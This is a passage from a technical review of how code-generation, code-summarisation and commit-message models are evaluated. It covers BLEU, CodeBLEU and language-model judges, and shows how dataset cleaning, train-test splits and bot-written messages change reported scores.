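Evtikhiev and colleagues concluded that a score difference of at least 5 points on CoNaLa, or 2 points on Hearthstone, a dataset of game cards, is necessary to claim with 95% certainty that developers would prefer one model. These thresholds are often too low for BLEU itself. On CoNaLa, BLEU disagreed with the developers on 12% of the pairs that it separated by 5 to 10 points, and the rate fell below 5% only for differences above 10 points. For chrF, the rate between 5 and 10 points was 2.8%. On Hearthstone, BLEU disagreed with the graders on 27.3% of the pairs that it separated by 4 points or more.

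The Hearthstone result needs some caution because it comes from 66 cards, four graders and synthetic versions of two real models. The graders couldn't rank those two real models with 95% confidence. Some of the disagreements may have arisen only because there were too few cards for the grades to show a real difference. In both studies, the synthetic models also shared most of their outputs, so hundreds of pairs provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent models would.

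Evtikhiev and colleagues advise against claiming that one model is better than another when their scores differ by less than two points, even if the difference is statistically significant. Using a larger test set would therefore not be enough to support the claim.

### BLEU for programs that pass and fail

BLEU can be checked against test results as well as human grades. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex and HumanEval. They took many programs they had already run against tests, computed BLEU between each program and the reference solution, and compared the scores of correct and incorrect programs for the same problem.

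The BLEU scores of programs that passed and programs that failed overlapped considerably. In the charts for four randomly chosen problems, no cut-off would cleanly separate the two groups. Chen and colleagues concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean that a model writes correct code more often.

This is strong evidence against using BLEU to decide whether a particular program works, but weaker evidence against using it to compare models, because errors on single programs can partly cancel out in an average. In the CoNaLa table, BLEU ranks the first four models in the same order as the developers did. It misranks the fifth, whose training differed most from that of the others.

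### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to keep BLEU's convenience while taking account of how programs work. Their metric is a weighted sum:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

- The weighted BLEU looks at single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `return` or `int`, five times the weight of other tokens.
- The syntax match is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the output's tree. It ignores names, so renaming a variable costs nothing here.
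- The data-flow match is the share of the reference's links between variables that also occur in the output. A link records where a variable's value comes from.

The data-flow match can catch mistakes that the other three parts miss. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function that should return `y` returns `x` instead. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax match is 100, but the data-flow match falls because the returned value comes from a different variable.

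It would help much less with the loop above. Replacing `n` with `n - 1` adds a constant but leaves most of the links between variables unchanged. The correct line with `sum` has a very different syntax tree from the loop, so it would still score poorly on syntax.

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on systems that generate Java from descriptions, translate Java to C#, or repair Java methods. Ten programmers rated outputs for 50 examples of each task on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation between each metric and the average human rating of each system, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

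| Task | Systems compared | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4 | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| Translation | 4 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Repair | 3 | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

Each of these high correlations rests on only three or four points. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. So the experiment shows that both metrics put a few clearly different systems in the right order, but it can't show that CodeBLEU follows human judgement better than BLEU does.

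A more serious problem is that the three systems had BLEU scores between 90 and 93 on the repair task, yet the programmers rated their outputs between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. A bug fix often changes only a few tokens, so a model that returns the faulty method unchanged would score very well. CodeBLEU was hardly better, with scores between 80 and 84. Exact match did best on this task, probably because a small bug often has only one natural fix.

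CodeXGLUE adopted CodeBLEU for its generation task all the same, as *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) records.

Evtikhiev and colleagues' results for CodeBLEU are mixed. On CoNaLa, CodeBLEU scores put Codex clearly ahead, while BLEU scores do not. But the CodeBLEU scores for the three versions of TranX differ by at most 1.3 points, although the developers' grades differ by more than 13. Across all the CoNaLa pairs, CodeBLEU's results differed from the developers' 16.5% of the time, compared with 18% for BLEU and 8.5% for chrF. CoNaLa's one-line answers are a hard test for CodeBLEU because they contain so little structure. The Hearthstone programs are longer, but CodeBLEU's disagreement rate there was 62.5%, the worst of the six metrics, mostly because its scores showed no significant difference where the graders' did. chrF, which compares characters,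 did better than CodeBLEU on both datasets.

### When similarity scores are still useful

Evtikhiev and colleagues nevertheless defended similarity scores. They pointed out that tests take work to write for each new language or type of task, and that a weak model may fail almost all of them, which makes it hard to tell whether a new version has improved. Some failed answers are also more useful than others. If asked to remove the `None` values from a dictionary, one model might write a nearly correct filter with a stray bracket, while another might list all the values. Both answers fail, but a developer could fix the first in seconds.

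The argument was stronger in 2022, when many models failed almost everything. It still applies to code that researchers cannot easily run. *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation* (2025) covers both metrics that compare the translated code with a reference and metrics based on running test cases.

Comments and other prose can't be tested by running them. *PassSum* (2026), which presents a summarisation model, still reports BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, a metric based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. Because such scores may not reflect quality, five graduate students, all experienced Java programmers, also assessed summaries from PassSum and its strongest competitor for 200 methods. Using both methods is sensible because the automatic scores cover the whole test set with little effort, and the human ratings can show whether the difference between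 the models matters to a reader.

### Language models as judges

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to rate outputs. The judge receives the task, the output and a set of criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score or picks the better of two outputs. Unlike BLEU, it can in principle recognise that `sum` and a loop do the same thing. *CodeJudge* (2024) introduced an early method of this kind, which assesses whether code is correct without test cases. By October 2025, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) had reviewed 42 studies of such judges.

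For prose, language-model judges seem to be a clear improvement. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) compared a language model's ratings with n-gram metrics and embedding-based metrics. Embedding-based metrics turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compare the lists. The human ratings came from Roy and colleagues and from *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), whose participants each assessed 210 functions. The language model was best at predicting people's overall scores, but it had no significant advantage at predicting their ratings of how similar a summary was to the reference.

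The same study found a risk that the judge favors summaries written by the same model. The study therefore recommends using an embedding-based metric alongside the judge. This matters for benchmarks because a company could easily end up using one of its models to mark another.

*Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, reports similar results for GPT-4, by now an old model. In the studies it covers, GPT-4's ratings of code summaries and commit messages generally agreed with people's ratings more closely than BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores did. However, one of the studies found that automatic metrics also matched people's preferences well.

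Using models to judge code is less settled. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes these judges as promising but fragile, because they approximate human preferences on average but their decisions depend on the choice of model, the task format and the prompt wording. It also covers CodeJudgeBench, which tests 26 judges on pairs of programs, repairs or sets of tests. In each pair, one answer is already known to be good and the other bad, and the judge has to pick the better one. For code, measuring whether a judge is right is more useful than measuring whether it agrees with people, since people can also overlook a wrong `n - 1`.

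Agreement with people is usually the only standard available for prose, but it is hard to measure. One study of commit messages compared GPT-4's scores with the average ratings of six people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't show how well any one of the six would have agreed with the other five. A judge with moderate agreement is about as good as a person if a single person agrees only moderately with the rest, but worse than any of them if people agree closely.

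The paper therefore measures how well each human rater agrees with the others, as a baseline for the judge. It also tests whether the choice of examples can make a judge look better than it is. If researchers select messages on which the human raters disagreed, that selection lowers each rater's agreement with the others, and the judge may appear to beat them without being more accurate.

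## Did millions of function-comment pairs make code summarisation easier to measure?

Larger collections of functions and comments mostly did not make code summarisation easier to measure. They improved the models and gave researchers test sets of about 100,000 methods. But the way researchers cleaned the comments and split them between training and testing could change a score by more than the gap between two competing models. The datasets are still in use, though most of the models in these studies are long out of date.

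### From question titles to Javadoc

An early dataset came from Stack Overflow instead of from comments. *Summarizing Source Code using a Neural Attention Model* (Iyer, Konstas and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model called CODE-NN, trained on code from accepted answers with the question's title as its description. The researchers started with 934,464 posts about the language C# and kept the 145,841 whose accepted answer contained exactly one piece of code. Many titles described the programmer's difficulty instead of the code, such as "How can I make this query easier to write?". They used a classifier to filter these out, which left 66,015 C# pairs, plus 32,337 for the database language SQL. The classifier's accuracy was a little over 73%, so it probably misjudged about one title in four.

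Iyer and colleagues supplemented these titles by having annotators write two more for each of 200 pieces of code from the test data. They used half of the 200 to tune the model and the other half to evaluate it. The extra titles were necessary because correct descriptions of the same code can have almost no words in common. For example, one SQL query had the descriptions "Get the second largest value of a column" and "Retrieve the next max record in a table".

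The datasets that followed were larger and mostly had one reference answer per function. Miceli Barone and Sennrich's Python docstring corpus of 2017 used the whole docstring as the reference, which made some references very long. Other researchers processed the corpus in their own ways, so two papers that name it may have tested on different functions. Gros and colleagues used a version with 74,860 functions, and a Python dataset that seems to descend from the same corpus has 105,540.

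TL-CodeSum (2018) has 87,136 Java methods from 9,732 GitHub projects with at least 20 stars. Some papers give its size as 69,708, which counts only the training set.

FunCom (2019) was about 25 times larger. LeClair, Jiang and McMillan (2019), in *A Neural Model for Generating Natural Language Summaries of Program Subroutines*, built it from Sourcerer, an existing collection of Java code. According to LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, the raw data held 51.8 million methods and 7.1 million comments, and 2,149,121 pairs remained after filtering. The dataset therefore includes only about 4% of the methods, all of them documented.

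### How a comment becomes a reference answer

Suppose the method `max` from the first section has a longer comment:

```java
/**
 * Returns the largest value in the
 * <b>values</b> array.
 *
 * @param values the numbers to compare
 */
```

This is a Javadoc comment, which Java tools can convert into documentation pages. A script turns it into a reference answer in roughly five steps.

1. It finds a method with a Javadoc comment and skips methods without one.
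2. It keeps the first sentence, because Java programmers by convention put the summary there.
3. It strips the formatting tags, punctuation and capitals, which leaves "returns the largest value in the values array".
4. It applies filters. For FunCom, the comment had to be in English and have 3 to 13 words, and the method could have at most 100 words. LeClair and colleagues also removed files that contained the phrase "generated by", since a program had probably written them.
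5. It assigns the pair to the training, validation or test set.

Small mistakes in this script produce wrong references. If it takes the first line instead of the first sentence, the reference is "returns the largest value in the". If it removes the angle brackets but not the letter between them, the reference contains a stray "b" on either side of "values". A model that has learned the script's mistakes then scores higher than one that writes the correct sentence.

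Both mistakes occur in real datasets. Shi, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Building on the Rock?*, found a FunCom reference that breaks off at "returns the high value", although the programmer had continued on the next line with "for an item within a series". The Java part of CodeSearchNet, a large dataset built mainly for code search, contains "p builds the jaspic application context p". (This is a different team from Shi, Wang and colleagues, who compared versions of BLEU.)

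Nine people examined 1,600 pairs from four datasets and sorted the problems they found into 12 types. Shi, Mu and colleagues then wrote rules to detect each type automatically and ran them on all the data. The table shows the most common types as percentages of each dataset. One pair can have several problems.

| Problem | FunCom | TL-CodeSum | CodeSearchNet, Java | Python docstrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
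| First sentence cut short | 17.1 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| Extra text after the first sentence | 0.0 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Leftover tags or web addresses | 9.7 | 3.2 | 24.4 | 0.5 |
| Names in the comment split into words | 24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Routine code, such as getters and setters | 29.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 0.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Any of the 12 problems | 65.8 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 31.2 |

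FunCom, the largest dataset, has the highest rate, at 65.8%, but the share of its references that are wrong is smaller. Almost 30% of the pairs contain routine code, such as a getter, a short method that returns a stored value. The comment on a getter is usually correct but too easy to be informative. Another 24% have a name like `jTextField` written as "j text field", which most readers would understand.

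The rules miss comments that are well formed but wrong. One TL-CodeSum comment says "return pointer", but the method returns nothing. The rules seem accurate for the problems they target, with F1 scores of at least 93% for every type. Those scores are probably a little optimistic, because the team adjusted the rules until they did well on the examples set aside for checking them.

### What cleaning did to the scores

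Shi, Mu and colleagues trained three models on the original data, on the cleaned data, and on a random subset of the original data as large as the cleaned set. The random subset shows how much a model loses simply by having fewer examples. These are the BLEU scores for NCS, a model with the Transformer design that most language models now use:

| Training data | FunCom | TL-CodeSum | CodeSearchNet, Java | Python docstrings |
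|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.42 | 27.09 | 3.02 | 11.36 |
| Random subset | 5.31 | 23.89 | 2.88 | 10.17 |
| Cleaned | 7.64 | 31.38 | 3.87 | 16.48 |

The cleaned data gave the best score in all four columns, and also for the other two models. On FunCom the gain was only about one point, even though cleaning removed 39% of the pairs and changed another 27%.

Part of the gain must come from matching the test set's format, because all the models were tested on comments cleaned with the same rules. In one example, models trained on the original data wrote "code", left over from a formatting tag, on either side of a variable name. After retraining on cleaned data, they reproduced the reference exactly, and BLEU rose from 53 to 100. Readers would surely prefer the comment without the leftover tags, but they would not find it twice as informative. The experiment also doesn't show how much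 noise distorted earlier published results, since that would require scoring the same models on the original test comments too.

### Splitting by function or by project

LeClair and McMillan began with two papers that had adapted CODE-NN to Java and reported very different BLEU scores for it, 6.3 and 25.3. The datasets differed in size, and only one team replaced rare words with a placeholder in the test comments as well as the training comments. That probably raised its score, because a model can match a placeholder without predicting the word it replaced.

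LeClair and McMillan measured the effect of such choices by using one standard neural translation model and changing only how they prepared FunCom. They split the data in two ways. Splitting by function shuffles all the methods, so methods from one project can end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by project keeps each project's methods together in one set. They made four random splits of each kind, plus four more by project with the automatically generated code left in.

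| Preparation | BLEU on the four splits | Average |
|---|---|---|
| By project | 17.81, 16.73, 17.11, 17.99 | 17.41 |
| By function | 20.97, 23.74, 23.67, 23.68 | 23.02 |
| By project, generated code kept | 19.11, 19.09, 18.04, 15.66 | 17.98 |

Splitting the dataset by function rather than by project raised the average score by 5.6 points, or 32%, though the paper's abstract gives the increase as more than 33%. Methods in the same project share vocabulary, and some are variants of one another with the same name and nearly the same comment. LeClair and McMillan call the increase false because a model normally won't have seen the project it has to describe.

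They also discuss an exception, a tool inside a programmer's editor, which can legitimately learn from the rest of the project. A fair test of such a tool would train it only on code older than the method it has to describe, which a random shuffle does not ensure.

The evidence on generated code is much weaker. Keeping this code raised the average score by 0.6 points, less than the difference between two random splits, but it made the scores less stable, and one of the four was the lowest in the table.

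Even without generated code, scores varied by up to 1.3 points across the splits by project, although each test set had about 100,000 methods. Those methods came from only about 1,400 projects, and methods in the same project resemble each other, so they carry less information than 100,000 unrelated methods would. The training data also changed with each split, which adds some variation. Gros and colleagues saw a far larger spread on another Java dataset of 588,108 examples, where a simple search method scored from 20.6 to 48.4 across ten different splits by project.

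Shi, Wang and colleagues found a larger effect of splitting on CodeSearchNet's Java methods. NCS scored 25.17 when they split by method, 17.96 when they kept each class together, and 6.66 when they split by project. They concluded that the ranking of the five models they tested stayed basically the same, which is roughly right, but the gaps between the models changed. NCS led its nearest rival by 5.6 points when the data was split by method, but the three best models were within 0.2 points of each other when it was split by project, so the benchmark no longer separated them.

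### Different datasets, different winners

The ranking also depends on the dataset. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained and tested the same five models on each of three Java datasets, using the dataset's usual split.

| | TL-CodeSum | FunCom | CodeSearchNet, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 69,708 | 1,908,694 | 454,044 |
| CODE-NN | 28.24 | 12.64 | 3.32 |
| Deepcom | 15.65 | 9.12 | 1.98 |
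| Astattgru | 25.90 | 15.58 | 5.01 |
| Rencos | 42.46 | 15.47 | 6.65 |
| NCS | 39.50 | 18.07 | 6.66 |

TL-CodeSum, the smallest dataset, has by far the highest scores. It is split by method and contains many duplicates, so test methods are often the same as, or close to, methods in the training set. This particularly helps Rencos, which searches the training set for similar code before it generates a comment. Rencos comes first on TL-CodeSum but is 2.6 points behind NCS on FunCom, so a researcher who tested only on TL-CodeSum could easily conclude that retrieval was the best approach. CODE-NN also beats Astattgru on TL-CodeSum but loses to it on the other two datasets.

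Shi, Wang and colleagues tested four models on code prepared with all 16 combinations of four common operations, such as putting everything in lower case or splitting names into words. The models ranked in the same order every time, but their scores changed. NCS, for example, scored between 11.12 and 13.67. Only splitting names made a statistically significant difference on average. Scores from different papers are therefore risky to compare, because a 2.5-point gain could come entirely from how the code was prepared.

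Gros and colleagues tested a method that needs no summarisation model. For each test function, they used an ordinary search engine to find the most similar function in the training data and copied its comment. This scored 32.7 on one version of the Python docstring corpus, compared with 32.5 for a Transformer. On FunCom it scored 18.1, compared with 19.6 for the neural model of LeClair and colleagues. As the previous section described, annotators' ratings don't reliably follow metric differences of less than two points, and the neural model's lead on FunCom is only 1.5.

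Copying failed on CODE-NN's data, where it scored 7.6 against the model's 20.4, probably because Stack Overflow discourages repeated questions. It failed completely on German-English translation, scoring 2.2 against 42.7. So copying succeeds on mined comments because they are repetitive enough that someone else's comment is often nearly as good a match as a new one.

### Did the models need millions of pairs?

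More training data helped the older models. Shi, Wang and colleagues kept a FunCom test set fixed and trained NCS on 69,708, then 454,044, then 1,908,694 pairs. Its score rose from 14.70 to 23.10 and then 29.03. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, but NCS's lead over Rencos grew from half a point to more than five. Some of the improvement may have come from overlap between training and test projects, because the datasets were split by method and the larger training sets contained more methods from the test projects.

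Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization*, tried the opposite and removed training pairs. They started with the versions of TL-CodeSum and FunCom that Shi, Mu and colleagues had cleaned, which still contained comments that didn't describe their code. For example, the comment "Invoked AFTER the command is executed." may be true, but it doesn't explain that the method collects a set of features.

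To find such pairs, Vitale and colleagues used SIDE, a metric trained on examples of suitable and unsuitable comments to score how well a comment fits a piece of code, from −1 to 1. They tried several cut-offs, and the strictest kept only pairs scoring at least 0.9, about half of each dataset. For comparison, they picked the same number of pairs at random. They then trained CodeT5+, a model already trained on a large amount of code and comments, on each selection.

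They tested on two small sets that people had checked by hand. One has 218 Java methods from CoderEval, a code generation benchmark, each with the project's original comment and another that a developer wrote for the benchmark. The other has 892 methods with three alternative summaries each. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Training pairs | CoderEval, original comments | CoderEval, new comments | 892 methods |
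|---|---|---|---|
| FunCom, all 1,184,438 | 14.25 | 5.93 | 6.77 |
| FunCom, 540,170 most coherent | 13.65 | 6.78 | 6.81 |
| FunCom, 540,170 at random | 13.67 | 6.88 | 5.84 |
| TL-CodeSum, all 53,597 | 11.72 | 6.41 | 6.37 |
| TL-CodeSum, 26,258 most coherent | 11.60 | 6.56 | 5.62 |
| TL-CodeSum, 26,258 at random | 10.77 | 6.12 | 5.85 |

Removing the less coherent half of the training pairs made no statistically significant difference to the scores, and on FunCom it cut the estimated training time from about 200 hours to 90. But keeping a random half worked almost as well. Across two datasets, three test sets and three metrics, selecting by coherence was significantly better than random selection only once, in BLEU on the test set of 892 methods after training on FunCom, and the effect size was negligible.

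Vitale and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain many pairs from which a model learns nothing new. This is consistent with how well copying works. It may also matter that CodeT5+ had already learned to connect code and comments before training on either dataset, whereas NCS had to learn everything from them. The datasets also had little incoherence to remove, since the average SIDE score was above 0.8 in both. With 218 test methods, the study could also have missed a small benefit from selecting coherent pairs.

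### Are mined comments still the reference answers?

The first two columns of scores in that table are for the same summaries of the same methods, scored against different reference comments. Changing the references lowered the score of the model trained on all of FunCom from 14.25 to 5.93, and the other models' scores also fell by roughly half. Models trained on mined comments had probably learned how programmers phrase them, and CodeT5+ may also have seen some of the original comments in its earlier training. In either case, the higher score is not evidence of a better description.

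Large language models that are only prompted are at a disadvantage here, as Codex probably was on CoNaLa. A model that has not been trained on FunCom cannot be expected to write 3 to 13 words in the style of a Javadoc first sentence. Adding that `max` crashes on an empty array makes its description more useful but lowers its BLEU score.

Researchers still use reference comments, and PassSum's evaluation included them in 2026. Vitale and colleagues trained on mined comments and tested on hand-checked ones, much as Iyer and colleagues had done in 2016. Vitale's team still had to discard about a dozen of CoderEval's original comments, including one that was only an instruction to copy the documentation from elsewhere.

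A language model can judge a summary without a reference comment, so researchers could also test on methods that have no comments, which FunCom had to leave out. These made up about 86% of the methods in FunCom's raw data, and they are the ones a programmer would most want summarised.

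## Why did commit message scores fall when the data were cleaned?

Commit message scores fell because cleaning removed messages that a model could reproduce almost word for word. About one in six test messages came from a bot or followed a stock phrase. On a widely used Java dataset, removing them cut one neural model's BLEU score from 31.92 to 14.19. Later datasets were much larger, but the choice of filter or split could still change which model scored highest. Most of these models are now out of date.

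### What a commit records

A commit is a saved change to a repository, together with a short message from whoever made it. The diff is the change itself. It marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and usually includes a few unchanged lines on either side. If a programmer repairs a faulty version of the method `max`, the diff looks like this:

```diff
     for (int v : values) {
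-        if (v < best) best = v;
+        if (v > best) best = v;
     }
```

The model writes a message from this diff, and the reference answer is the programmer's own, ideally something like "Fix max returning the minimum".

Developers generally agree that a good commit message explains what changed and why, but someone in a hurry may write only "fix bug". *CommitBench* (Schall, Czinczoll and de Melo, 2024) cites a study of five open-source projects in which an average of 44% of the messages needed improvement. A model that names the bug loses points when the reference message it is compared with says only "fix bug".

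Many projects use bots that make routine changes and fill in the commit message from a template. These messages may be accurate, but a short script could produce them, so a model that reproduces them has not shown much ability.

### From two million commits to 32,000

Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017), in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*, started with about 2 million commits from the 1,000 Java projects with the most stars on GitHub. They kept the first sentence of each message and removed merges (which combine two lines of work), rollbacks and very large diffs, which left 1.8 million commits. Their model could not handle long inputs, so they limited diffs to 100 tokens and messages to 30. Only 75,000 commits met both limits. Finally, they kept only the messages that began with a verb and its object, such as "delete a method", because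 many of the others were badly written.

That left about 32,000 pairs, less than 2% of the original commits. Jiang and colleagues chose 3,000 at random for testing, 3,000 for validation and the rest for training. The dataset and the model both became known as CommitGen.

The model's BLEU score was 31.92, compared with 3.63 for an older translation system. The older system was easy to beat because its messages were, in total, more than five times as long as the references.

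Jiang and colleagues also asked 20 people, 18 of them professional programmers, to rate how close the generated messages were in meaning to the references, from 0 to 7. Of the 983 messages they rated, 248 received a 0 and 234 received a 7, each far more than any score in between.

### Where the points came from

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, investigated why the model did so well. Two raters read 200 randomly chosen outputs and judged 71 of them good, meaning a score of 6 or 7. For 70 of those 71, the training set contained a nearly identical message attached to a similar diff.

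Many of the good outputs also matched references that were hardly worth generating. Liu and colleagues found two kinds:

- Bot messages made up 12.8% of the test set. All the ones they identified came from a single bot in one project, Liferay Portal, and consisted of "ignore update" and a file name.
- Trivial messages made up 3.2%. People had written these, but they contained little more than the name of the changed file, as in "update changelog".

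The verb-and-object filter could not catch either kind, because it checked only grammar.

Liu and colleagues removed these commits from the training, validation and test sets, and retrained the model with the original code. BLEU fell by 55.5%, to 14.19. On the original data, 38.1% of the model's single tokens and 29.7% of its four-token sequences matched the reference messages. The small drop between those figures suggests the model was reproducing many messages whole. On the cleaned data, the figures were 24.8% and 9.9%.

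Cleaning had also made the training set about 16% smaller, which Liu and colleagues acknowledged might explain part of the fall. *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later provided numbers that can be used to check this. They trained the model on the original data and scored the two parts of the test set separately, using B-Norm, a smoothed version of BLEU that ignores capitalization.

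| Test messages | Share of test set | B-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Bot and trivial messages | 16% | 94.43 |
| All other messages | 84% | 19.09 |
| Whole test set | 100% | 31.11 |

Bot and trivial messages made up about a sixth of the messages but contributed about 15 points (0.16 × 94.43) to the overall score of 31, or almost half. When Tao and colleagues retrained the model on the smaller, cleaned training set, its score on the other messages rose from 19.09 to 21.60. The smaller training set therefore can't explain the fall, which happened because removing the bot and trivial messages made the test much harder.

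### Copying the most similar commit

Since nearly all the good outputs had close matches in the training set, Liu and colleagues tried searching for the match directly. Their method, NNGen, counts how often each token occurs in the new diff and finds the five training diffs with the most similar counts. It then uses BLEU to choose the closest of the five, because BLEU accounts for word order, and copies that commit's message unchanged.

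NNGen scored 38.55 on the original data and 16.42 on the cleaned data, higher than the neural model both times. It took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the neural model had needed 38 hours of training on a graphics card.

Human ratings showed a smaller advantage for NNGen. Six PhD students rated both methods' messages against the references for 200 cleaned commits, on a scale from 0 to 4. NNGen averaged 1.46 and the neural model 1.34, a statistically significant difference, but the share of high-quality messages was almost the same (27.8% and 27.4%). More than half of each method's messages were rated poor.

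The neural model did better on 30 of the 200 commits. In 20 of these, both messages were bad, but the neural model's had the right verb. In nine others, its message was identical to one in the training set apart from capitals. The last was a new message, "Prepare release HikariCP - 1.3.9", but the release was 1.3.8.

The original score of 31.92 therefore mostly measured how often commits repeat and was not evidence that the model could explain an unfamiliar change.

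### MCMD: the winner depends on the split

NNGen's matches usually come from the same project as the commit it is describing. *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours* (Etemadi and Monperrus, 2020) showed that in most cases NNGen gained nothing from other projects' commits, and that a simpler version without them scored higher. A random split is ideal for such a method because it puts commits from one project in both the training and test sets.

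Tao and colleagues tested this on a much larger dataset, MCMD. To build it, they collected 3.69 million commits from the 100 most-starred projects in each of five languages. They removed merges, rollbacks and the kinds of noise that Liu and colleagues had identified, then sampled 450,000 commits per language, 2.25 million in total. They split the data in three ways: at random, by time (training on older commits and testing on newer ones) and by project. The table shows average B-Norm scores over the five languages.

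| Model | Random | By time | By project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 17.82 | 9.86 | 5.97 |
| PtrGNCMsg | 16.74 | 12.98 | 8.61 |
| NMT | 14.18 | 8.41 | 6.46 |
| CommitGen | 14.12 | 6.82 | 5.83 |
| CoDiSum | 13.01 | 10.69 | 7.76 |

(The paper gives CoDiSum's average by time as 11.17, but its scores for the five languages average 10.69.)

NNGen ranks first when the data are split randomly, third when they are split by time, and fourth when they are split by project. PtrGNCMsg ranks first on both of the harder splits, time and project, probably because it can copy unfamiliar names from the diff into its message.

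The right split depends on how people will use the model. *ATOM* (2019), which also reported lower scores when it split its data by project, argued that such a split may not suit commit messages, because changes in one project may have no counterpart in another. Tests by Tao and colleagues give this some support. On single projects, the NMT model averaged 3.57 when trained only on other projects and 14.45 when trained only on the project's own commits. As with code summaries, splitting by time is therefore the fairest test of a tool for an established project, while splitting by project shows how it would do in a new one.

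Scores also depended on the BLEU variant. Tao and colleagues found that "fix merge conflicts", compared with the reference "Fix merge conflicts", scored 100 on B-Norm but 0 on the unsmoothed BLEU that Jiang and colleagues had used. The capital letter prevents one word from matching, and a three-word message has no four-word sequences to match.

### CommitChronicle and CommitBench

The next two datasets drew on far more projects and made different choices about filtering.

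| Dataset | Commits collected | Commits kept | Projects | Main split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommitGen | about 2 million | 32,208 | 1,000 | random |
| MCMD | 3.69 million | 2.25 million | 500 | random, by time, by project |
| CommitChronicle | 27.4 million | 10.7 million | about 11,900 | by project |
| CommitBench | 23.3 million | 1.66 million | about 72,000 | random |

Eliseeva, Golubev and colleagues (2023), in *From Commit Message Generation to History-Aware Commit Message Completion*, introduced CommitChronicle, a dataset covering 20 programming languages. They removed merges, commits by bots, commits with trivial messages or extreme lengths, and 4.6 million commits with duplicate messages or diffs. They also removed 3.2 million training commits whose authors appeared in the validation or test projects, so that a model couldn't learn a test author's style.

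But they did not require short diffs or a verb and object in the message, because these rules exclude most real commits. The 100-token limit on diffs alone would have removed 84% of the dataset. Such rules can also raise scores. A model that Jiang and colleagues had earlier trained without the verb-and-object filter scored 32.81 on test messages that passed the filter and 23.10 on an unfiltered test set.

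Eliseeva and colleagues measured the effect on RACE (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a model that retrieves a similar commit and uses its message as a guide. RACE received the first quarter of each message and had to continue it. It scored 23.48 on commits that passed three of the older filters and 6.16 on commits that failed all three. When it also saw the author's earlier messages, the scores were 29.39 and 5.52, a fivefold difference.

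The older filters clearly selected easier commits, but the difference in difficulty is probably smaller than these figures suggest. RACE predicted the first token of the continuation almost equally well in both groups (49.91% and 47.68%). It could generate at most 15 tokens, which must have lowered its BLEU score on longer messages.

The leading models scored almost the same on CommitChronicle. When they wrote the whole message from the diff, RACE scored 15.32 and the other two scored 15.15 and 15.12. With 204,336 test commits, RACE's lead was statistically significant, but a reader would be unlikely to notice a difference of 0.2 points.

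Schall and colleagues filtered more heavily for CommitBench. They dropped messages shorter than eight tokens, diffs longer than 512, duplicate diffs, and commits that mostly changed files outside six programming languages. They split the data at random, arguing that with 72,000 projects the overlap between training and test data hardly matters. They called the difference from a split by project negligible, but for CodeTrans, the best of the models they retested, BLEU fell from 5.3 to 2.8 when they split by project. ROUGE-L fell less, from 22.1 to 18.6.

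The ranking of the models also changed between datasets. On MCMD's 500 projects, NNGen beat CodeTrans on BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. On CommitBench, NNGen still led on BLEU, 9.6 to 5.3, but CodeTrans scored higher on METEOR and ROUGE-L, so which model ranked first depended on the metric.

More careful filtering did not solve the problem of scoring against a single reference message. In one of Schall and colleagues' examples, the programmer had written "modify the testcase". A model trained on MCMD wrote "modify the codec". The same model trained on CommitBench wrote "Correctly reset the reader index in PlainTextMessageCodec". The second model message is far more informative but gets a lower score.

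### Language models against the original messages

As with code comments, mined references put prompted language models at a disadvantage. On a sample of 4,025 CommitChronicle commits, GPT-3.5 scored 11.48 and RACE scored 17.54. GPT-3.5 scored lower partly because it wrote longer continuations and sometimes ignored the beginning of the message it was supposed to continue.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, found the same ranking on samples from MCMD. Six of the researchers took cases where GPT-3.5 had scored much lower than RACE and checked whether GPT-3.5's messages and the programmers' own, which served as the references, stated what had changed and why. GPT-3.5's messages did so more often. This is good evidence that the references were poor, but weaker evidence that GPT-3.5's messages were better, because the researchers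 checked whether a message gave a reason, not whether the reason was true.

The team then selected 4,000 commits in eight languages, from MCMD and CommitChronicle, whose original messages contained both elements. The ranking reversed:

| Model | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 19.90 | 10.52 | 18.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.15 | 18.80 | 18.27 |

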